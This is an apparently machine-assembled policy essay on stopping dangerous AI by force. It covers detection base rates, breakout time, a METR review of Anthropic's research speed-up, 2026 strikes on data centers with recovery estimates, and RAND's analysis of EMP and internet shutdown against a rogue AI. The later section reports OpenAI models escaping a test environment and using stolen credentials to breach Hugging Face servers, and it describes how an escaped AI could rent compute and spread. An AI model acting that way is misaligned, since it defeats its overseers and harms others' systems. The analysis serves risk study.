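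False alarms could outnumber true ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government watches 1,000 suspect projects, 50 of which are dangerous, and has an indicator that flags 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The indicator would flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so only about 30 percent of the alarms would be true. It would also miss 10 dangerous projects.

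Most of the alarms are false because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. An official who forgot this might think a flagged project had an 80 percent chance of being dangerous. In the earlier toy model, a strike is worthwhile only if its expected loss is smaller than the chance of disaster times the chance that the strike prevents it. Suppose every dangerous project would end in disaster and a strike would prevent it half the time. The official would then accept an expected loss of up to 0.4, when the correct limit is about 0.15.

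The government could use a stricter indicator, but a stricter one would miss more dangerous projects. If it flagged 40 percent of the dangerous projects and 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would flag 20 dangerous projects and about 10 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would now be correct, but the government would miss 30 dangerous projects instead of 10.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of projects are dangerous, which in practice would be somebody's judgment. With the original indicator, about one alarm in thirteen is true if 1 percent of projects are dangerous, and two in three are true if 20 percent are. Two competent analysts who start from different estimates could therefore look at the same satellite image and give their president opposite advice. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the government checks a harmless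 project once a year, and each check has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 41 percent.

A government that thinks missing a real threat would be fatal will tolerate many false alarms. Arnold worries that this could start a spiral in which each side has a reason to attack first, because it fears that the other will attack once superintelligence seems close. Reassuring evidence helps only if the other side receives it in time and trusts it.

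### Would there be time to act?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the problem in terms of breakout time, the time a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. The threat of sabotage works only if other countries can detect the advance and respond in less time than that.

MIRI's Abecassis doubts that a government could know when to strike if its red line is a recursion. A rival might go quickly from something acceptable, such as AI that writes software on its own, to something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A government that waited for the recursion to begin would be reacting about as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they say leaves plenty of time to disrupt it.

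A year is probably plenty, but a few months may not be. Suppose a recursion takes nine months. If spies need three months to notice it, analysts need two to agree on what it means, and leaders need two to decide what to do, the sabotage has only two months to work. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so the projections are educated guesses. Barnett and Scher add that once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited computing power. They suggest that countries might have to delete such systems to restore a safe margin, but admit that verifying the deletion looks difficult.

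Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined exactly what would count, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague, but they think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

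Ambiguity can make a rival cautious, but it does not help a government find out what the rival has done. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, but a state could cross a red line in AI research without anyone outside the building knowing. A state that expects to go undetected has less reason to fear a strike.

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily, and a country that crossed the line would still be a long way from superintelligence. He acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier red lines if recursion turns out to be too late.

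An early red line is easier to apply because the government only has to determine whether a project is too big. But most projects that crossed it would be harmless at the time. If both countries had agreed to the limit, a violation would at least show bad faith. Without an agreement, a government would be attacking ordinary commercial data centers because of what someone might later do with them. The limit would also have to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

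### A test of visibility at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much access it takes to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined the American company Anthropic with its help. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up.

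METR needed a great deal of inside information to reach this conclusion. According to its summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), this included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently to discuss the analysis. The company supplied the data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

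A foreign government that relied on public signs would probably have missed the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, so it would not have shown in the size of Anthropic's data centers. The models behind it were also unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

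METR was still unsure, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Its view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it got more detailed information. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

Public statements were a poor substitute for this access. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with METR's figure, but a reader would have thought the speed-up was smaller.

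Anthropic had also set its own early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If an evaluator with private data and the staff's cooperation can't be certain whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to do much better.

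The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

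This is an imperfect test of what a rival state could learn, because METR asked for the data, whereas a spy agency would steal it. An agent who obtained METR's unredacted report, which is about 100 pages long, would know far more than the public does. But the agent's government would have only an uncertain estimate of how fast one company was improving its models, and it would still have to decide whether that was dangerous. METR did not find a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, since AI was mostly assisting people, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

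Governments may know little about AI development even in their own countries. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures to give the US government more visibility into automated AI research. If the government needs such measures to follow research at American companies, it presumably knows less about research in China.

### What could inspectors add?

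Inspections could remove many false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit all 135 flagged projects in the example, confirm 90 percent of the dangerous ones and clear 90 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 36 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so nearly 80 percent are true, up from 30 percent. The inspectors would still miss the 10 dangerous projects that the indicator never flagged, and would wrongly clear 4 more.

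In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

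Daley imagines a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Labs, cloud providers and operators of big computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A joint office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Special hardware might eventually prove how a chip had been used without revealing the details of the training. Each country would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI.

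This would make a huge training run much harder to hide, but it would do less to reveal a recursion. METR's findings suggest that the two governments could have received an accurate declaration of every large run at Anthropic and still not known that research was moving twice as fast. Barnett and Scher warn that if a dangerous capability needs only a little more training on an existing model, other countries may get very little notice.

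Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security points out that AI has no comparable signal. NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that treaties can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the energy, but the totals would not show what the chips and energy were being used for.

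Access also gives away secrets. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later war. He thinks AI makes this worse, because better analytical tools let inspectors detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records. A company could therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection even if its project was harmless, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of danger. Anthropic's redactions show how protective a company can be even with an evaluator it invited in.

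Incentives may be a bigger obstacle. Daley thinks mutual warning appeals to both countries if neither expects a small lead to last. If the lead could become permanent and decisive, the country ahead has little reason to give warning. According to the MAIM argument, rivals would resort to sabotage in exactly this situation. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The only way out he sees is to threaten things not clearly connected to dangerous AI, and the rival would have reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

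Spies provide some evidence to start with, and a government could demand inspections based on a suspicion, so the argument isn't completely circular. But inspectors would never remove all doubt. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear verification that negotiators should avoid worst-case thinking. That is good advice for reaching an agreement, but it is harder to follow for a government that believes a single missed project could permanently end its power.

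## How far would destroying data centers set an AI back?

Hackers have long attacked data centers, but militaries first struck the buildings in 2026, according to UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, a Taiwanese article that draws on CNN's reporting. Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers that year. None of them was trying to stop a superintelligence, but their strikes are the best evidence so far of how much damage such an attack does and how fast the owner recovers.

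### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, as The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* recounts. Another strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. The resulting outages affected some banks.

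AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. A customer who uses several zones can keep running if one fails. After the March strikes damaged one zone in Bahrain, AWS advised customers to move to other regions. Most had done so by April, when a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

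In September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Fighting had continued in the meantime, and in July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Nobody could verify the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*.

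### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September. On September 23, it destroyed the Kyiv site of the web host MiroHost. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* On September 25, Russia damaged a data center belonging to Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. But a strike on September 26 forced Cosmonova's data center to shut down and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

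Ukraine retaliated in October. Its drones hit three data centers of Yandex, often called Russia's Google, at Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. They then hit a site of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo on October 14, and one that serves the social network VKontakte on October 18. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes town in Russia* (2026) adds a reported attack that injured three people at a tax service data center in Gorodets on October 23, bringing the total to six sites in about two weeks.

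After Ukrainian strikes, Yandex had to halt its Sasovo data center completely, lost part of Kaluga and took Vladimir offline, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) describes Russians having trouble with banking, online shopping, maps, taxis and AI chatbots, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. Sberbank said its services ran normally, although The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* mentions users who had trouble with the bank's GigaChat model. Sberbank's Balakovo site was still under construction, so the bank may well have lost little there.

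By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services but not their full range, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). It also withdrew its financial forecast for 2026. Two of the data centers were still offline in mid-October, the researcher Oleg Shakirov noted in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. Most experts the Associated Press consulted for the Fortune article expected the physical repairs to take months, if not years.

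The strikes have continued. Russia said in November that it had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. On the night of December 2, Russia hit a data center in Dnipro that, according to its defense ministry, the Ukrainian military used to process intelligence and satellite images. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) could not establish how bad the damage was.

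### How much this says about frontier AI

These sites mostly ran ordinary cloud services, and none of them appears to have held the main training cluster of a leading AI developer. They were also small for frontier AI. Kaluga, which Yandex designed as its largest data center, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The first phase of the AI campus that the UAE is building with American companies is about sixteen times as large.

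Yandex's three supercomputers are the closest thing to a test of how far such strikes would set an AI back. Two were at Sasovo, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, all three were in the data centers that Ukraine struck. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. But neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026).

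Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race," a claim that is hard to assess because Russia was already far behind and estimates of the gap differ. Cyprus Mail puts the lag of Russian models at up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's figure of three to five years for the country. When the starting point is uncertain by several years, a delay of several months could easily go unnoticed. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the strikes added to existing shortages of chips and electricity.

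The 2026 strikes show fairly clearly that backup plans made for accidents can fail in a war. Companies prepare to lose one site because fires and power cuts usually affect one at a time, but an attacker can choose to hit several together. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, then lost the use of all or part of three within four days. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." A frontier developer with three or four large campuses would face the same problem.

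They also show that a company can recover its services much faster than its computing power. Email and payments need relatively few machines, so Yandex could presumably run them on the ones it had left. A developer partway through a huge training run can't do that, because the run needs most of the chips it was using. Three weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long a frontier AI project would take to recover.

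### Estimating the delay

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and an attack destroys a share f of it. The developer keeps 1 − f of what it had. If growth then resumes at its old pace, after t years the developer has (1 − f) × gᵗ. It is back where it started when this equals 1, which gives:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

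If computing power triples each year, losing half of it costs about 0.6 years and losing 90 percent costs about 2.1 years. Tripling is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share lost | Delay if computing doubles yearly | If it triples | If it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 50% | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
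| 99% | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

The faster the industry grows, the less time an attacker gains. This makes it harder to stop a race with a few strikes, because growth is likely to be fastest during a race.

The formula also suggests that small attacks cause little delay for each site destroyed. Suppose a developer has ten equal sites and its computing power triples each year. Destroying one site delays it by about five weeks, and destroying five delays it by 0.6 years. Once only two are left, destroying one of them adds another 0.6 years, as much as destroying the first five did. An attacker who wants a long delay therefore has to destroy nearly everything, and an attack on that scale looks much more like the start of a war. If computing power triples each year, an attack would have to destroy about 42 percent of American AI computing power to cause the six-month delay that Delaney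 required of an effective attack.

Growth might resume at a faster pace than before, however, because chip factories are usually far from the data centers that use the chips and would keep running after an attack on them. If every chip on order still arrives on schedule, the developer has gᵗ − f times its original computing power after t years, and recovers fully after ln(1 + f)/ln(g) years. If computing power was tripling each year, a developer that loses half recovers in about four months instead of eight, and one that loses 90 percent recovers in seven months instead of two years. Even a developer that lost everything would recover in under eight months. These estimates are optimistic for the developer, because the new chips need buildings and electricity, and the attack may have destroyed those too.

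For a country that can't buy chips freely, the error goes the other way. Shakirov notes that Russia has to import most data center equipment despite sanctions and high global demand. If an attack or an embargo cut the growth of a developer's computing power from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, losing half of that power would set the developer back 1.7 years, and losing 90 percent would set it back 5.7. A state that controlled the supply of chips could therefore cause a long delay with a modest amount of destruction. The embargo alone might achieve much of that delay.

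### What counts as a loss?

How far an attack sets a project back depends on how much of the lost computing power it can't replace from elsewhere. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips for research and 60 percent to serve customers, and loses half of the total. It can keep its research at full strength by moving chips from customers to research, though it could then serve only a sixth as many customers. A company might hesitate to do this because customers pay for the next data center, but a government that thought it was months from a decisive strategic advantage probably wouldn't.

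A government can also take computing power from other companies. After the October strikes, President Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if officials demand it for designated Russian services, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. Russia has little capacity to spare, since industry sources estimated that customers already occupied nearly 90 percent of its cloud capacity, and Moscow reportedly had about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity, less than the capacity of the Kaluga site alone. The United States and China have far more computing power to redistribute, though much of it may not suit large training runs.

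A project also needs its model weights and its staff. A developer that saves the weights every day and keeps a copy in another city would lose at most a day of training. If the only copy were destroyed, the developer would have to repeat the whole training run, which could take months on top of the time needed to replace the chips. Such a loss seems unlikely because backups are cheap, but *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some of Amazon's customers did lose data permanently. A secret government project also has a reason to keep few copies, since each one gives spies another chance to steal the weights.

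The researchers would probably survive a strike on a data center, because few of them work in one. MiroHost's employees were in a shelter elsewhere when the missiles came. The researchers would still know how they had built the model, and could keep looking for better algorithms. If computing power tripled every year, and better algorithms also doubled what each chip could do every year, losing half the chips would set the project back by less than five months. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so progress on algorithms would probably slow too.

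### Whose progress slows?

Even a short delay can be valuable to a government that fears a rival will dominate it. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that American and Chinese AI are only months apart, so a strike that set the leading country back eight months could put the attacker ahead. This makes a strike more tempting, and also makes it look to the victim like a bid for dominance.

A government that fears loss of control gains much less time. Suppose the leading project is a year from building an AI that nobody can control, and another project is three months behind it. Destroying the leader's data centers delays the disaster by three months, however long the leader takes to rebuild. To gain more time, the government would have to stop the second project too, and then the one behind that. For this purpose, an agreement that covers everyone is worth far more than a successful strike on one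 country.

The formula assumes an owner who buys new chips and starts again, so it doesn't apply to an AI that has already gone rogue. The setback to a rogue AI depends on whether it has copies elsewhere.

### Spreading out

Governments and companies have already responded to the 2026 strikes. The UAE had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. It will now probably build a network of data centers across the country instead, according to a Reuters report based on six unnamed people (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was proceeding as planned. Yandex also says it is moving to a more distributed model, and some Russian companies have started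 looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Dispersal protects a developer by reducing the share of its computing power that an attacker can destroy at once. If all of that power is on one campus, a single successful raid can destroy it. If it is spread equally across twenty sites and triples yearly, an attacker has to destroy fourteen of them to set the developer back a year. The attacker also has to find them all, and the remaining sites will be on alert after the first few strikes.

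Ukraine kept copies of critical data in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russia's strikes. Russian companies had less protection because the law required them to store data in Russia. An AI developer could keep weights and spare chips in an allied country, where an attacker would have to start a second war to reach them. But the developer would have to trust the ally, and few governments would be happy to keep their most powerful AI in another country.

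Training a single model across several sites is harder than running copies of it. The chips in a training run each process part of the data, then combine their results before moving on. Very fast cables carry this traffic within a building, but links between cities are slower and more expensive, so chips may sit idle while they wait for each other. Training across sites is still feasible, and Google reported as early as 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, though it had its own fast network to connect them. Developers can also let each site work alone for longer before combining results, at some risk of a worse model.

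An intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research, might be easier to disperse than a large training run. Much of its computing power would go to running those systems, and a copy in one city can write code or run a small experiment without constantly exchanging data with copies elsewhere. If so, the projects that rivals most want to stop could be among the easiest to spread out.

Smaller sites cost more per chip, because each one needs its own power supply, backup generators, network connections and guards. Reuters could not determine how much the UAE's changes would add to the cost or how long they would take. More sites also mean more staff with access to the weights, whom a spy could try to recruit.

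### Walls and air defenses

The UAE is also considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. These tend to be much smaller than a frontier AI campus, which produces too much heat to bury easily.

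People who know the industry disagree about how much cheaper measures can protect data centers. An executive at the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centers are essentially big warehouses full of very expensive equipment, with few ways to protect them from bombs and drones. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, told Stokel-Walker that operators could put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Both could be right, because screens may help against small drones but do very little against cruise missiles, and a government that wanted to stop a superintelligence would use more than small drones.

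Air defenses can stop missiles, but every country has too few. Russia has a huge territory to cover, and a shortage of American Patriot interceptors, which the Iran war made worse, has helped Russia strike Ukraine. According to The News International, governments rank data centers below oil refineries and desalination plants when deciding what to defend. That would probably change if a government believed that its future depended on one AI campus. Ukraine and Iran attacked commercial sites that nobody had treated as vital, so their success is weak evidence of how well a drone attack would work against a site that a great power had decided to defend.

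Companies have trouble defending themselves against drones. They can detect them with radar, cameras and radio sensors, but aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down aircraft without official permission, and some newer drones don't use radio control.

### Effects on investment

An attack can also slow AI by frightening investors. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease more than a year after the UAE announced that the company would take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt campus. The article does not establish that the strikes caused the delay, and OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE. Insuring Gulf data centers against war has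 also become more expensive.

For the Gulf states, this could matter more than the damage to Amazon's buildings. It matters much less for AI as a whole, because a developer that gives up on Abu Dhabi can build in Texas or Norway. A threat to one region mostly shifts data centers to other regions, unless suitable land and electricity are scarce everywhere else. An attack on data centers in the United States or China could have a larger effect, since those countries have most of the world's AI computing power and investors would have fewer alternatives.

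The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after the first Iranian strikes, and within about six months it was redesigning one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. A rival that survived a first attack would probably do the same, and the attacker would then need many more weapons to cause the same delay.

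## Could force stop an AI that has spread across many countries?

A rogue AI would be hardest to stop by military force if it were running as thousands of copies in dozens of countries. Nobody has reported an AI spreading on this scale, but some AIs have briefly escaped. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

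The article also quotes skeptics. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne calls the episode negligence. If they are right, the episode is weak evidence that an AI could escape from careful people. But an agent that copies itself to finish a customer's task could be just as hard to remove as one that does so to gain power.

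Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, describes how an AI could keep running after it escaped. It might rent computing power from a cloud company, or run unnoticed on hardware that someone else was paying for. OpenAI could not then switch it off, and the AI could spread further by hacking or getting money.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts rogue AIs by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves. During a short period he calls the self-exfiltration window, a capable AI that has just escaped still depends on machines that people can identify. A swarm of mediocre agents on cloud servers and home devices can be hard to eradicate just because there are so many.

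### The RAND study

The main study of last-resort measures is Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Vermeer, a physical scientist, told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that in discussions of such disasters "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

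He assumes an extreme emergency in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can act in the physical world through the systems it has entered, and can survive without human maintenance. He also assumes officials have already concluded that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Because he leaves out the problem of knowing when to strike, his conclusions are about as favorable to force as they could be.

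Vermeer considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own. He chooses three: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI that fights the rogue AI.

He left out bombing power plants and data centers because a quick initial look suggested it would be hard to do globally. There are thousands of data centers, and many copies of an AI might be running on smaller machines elsewhere. He also left out cutting power to particular sites, which is too local for his purpose, and trying to deter or persuade the AI, which is not a technical measure. He still thinks such alternatives are probably critical parts of a wider strategy.

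### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a burst of radio energy. Wires and other conductors below act as antennas and pick up a sudden voltage.

Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. The first, E1, reaches about 50,000 volts per meter at the worst spot on the ground and takes 2.5 billionths of a second to rise (Horton, 2019, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*). The second, E2, resembles a nearby lightning strike and is about 500 times weaker than E1. The third, E3, is only tens of volts per kilometer, but it lasts much longer and its voltage builds up along power lines. At 20 volts per kilometer, a 100-kilometer line would pick up 2,000 volts,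 and the resulting currents can damage transformers.

Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it does the most harm to electronics. At full strength, it would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter conductor, which could destroy small components connected to it. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the field to a tenth, leaving 50 volts. Large computing facilities may have more of this accidental shielding than most buildings, so the pulse might damage them least, even though they would be the attacker's main targets.

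A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the peak field stops rising above a certain yield. A higher explosion covers more ground, but with a weaker pulse. Vermeer estimates that one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but would produce more than 75 percent of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, an area the size of Iceland. He takes most of his technical data from Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a study prepared for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

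Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. At 100,000 square kilometers per explosion, covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometers of land would take 150. Covering all of it would take 1,500, close to the number of strategic warheads the United States keeps deployed. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one ionizes the air, which has to recover before the next pulse. The length of that recovery is unknown.

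The attack makes sense only if four conditions hold. One is that the pulse does enough damage to the computers or their power supply. Vermeer thinks nobody can know whether it would without setting off a real pulse, because the damage depends on each device's wiring, position and surroundings. Tests such as Starfish Prime in 1962 came long before modern data centers.

The attacker also needs enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Vermeer assumes the attacker would have enough for a small number of known targets, such as all of one country's data centers. But if officials know where the AI is, they can cut the power or send soldiers, with far less damage. An electromagnetic pulse is most attractive when they don't know where the AI is, but then they need to cover an enormous area.

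The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or well-protected backups might recover while humans were still trying to restore electricity. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, although the attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike unless the United States had convinced them otherwise. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions hold, especially if the attack has to be global.

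Experts disagree about how badly an electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility research group, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could cause a regional grid collapse but found no support for fears of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, Power Magazine reported. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) disputes EPRI's positions, drawing on a review that began at a meeting of nearly 200 specialists. EPRI's Randy Horton also warned against reading too much into the finding, because his team had studied only the transmission system and a pulse "would hit everything" (EPRI Journal, *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*).

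William Radasky, one of the engineers behind the Oak Ridge study, takes a graver view in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014). He thinks a single explosion over a continent could bring down the exposed power grids and disrupt communications, emergency services, and food and water supplies.

The attack looks like a poor option on either view. If EPRI is right, it would harm people less, but it might also do less damage to the AI. If Radasky is right, the AI's data centers would lose grid power, but many have their own generators, which most homes and grocery stores lack.

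### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting the internet would be less destructive. Without a network, a dispersed AI would lose the abilities that make it so dangerous, because it could not copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies.

The internet is hard to shut down because engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where separate networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. It also has satellites and many private links that bypass the public exchanges. Vermeer concludes that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Even disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

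He also considers disabling the systems that direct internet traffic and those that translate website names into numerical addresses. This might be more feasible, at least for a while, but it would require control over many organizations at once, some of them in other countries. It might also do little against the AI, because people need website names only to avoid remembering numbers, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

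Gruetzemacher points out that a shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt an AI, though he expects that the AI would probably go on spreading. A badly damaged internet could slow that spread considerably without doing much to stop existing copies from working together. If the AI's weights take up one terabyte, for example, copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days on a connection a hundred times slower. A thousand-word message to another copy would still arrive in a fraction of a second on the slower connection.

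Shutting down the internet would also harm people, because hospitals, banks, traffic control, armed forces and industrial plants all depend on it. In 2024, one cybersecurity company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though the internet kept running. Gruetzemacher warns that an outage lasting days could cause supply chains to break down completely. This is a guess, because nothing like it has ever happened, and nobody could test it safely beforehand.

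Even a perfect internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI in place. In Vermeer's words, the strategy would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and people would have to organize to eradicate those copies without the internet.

### AI that fights AI

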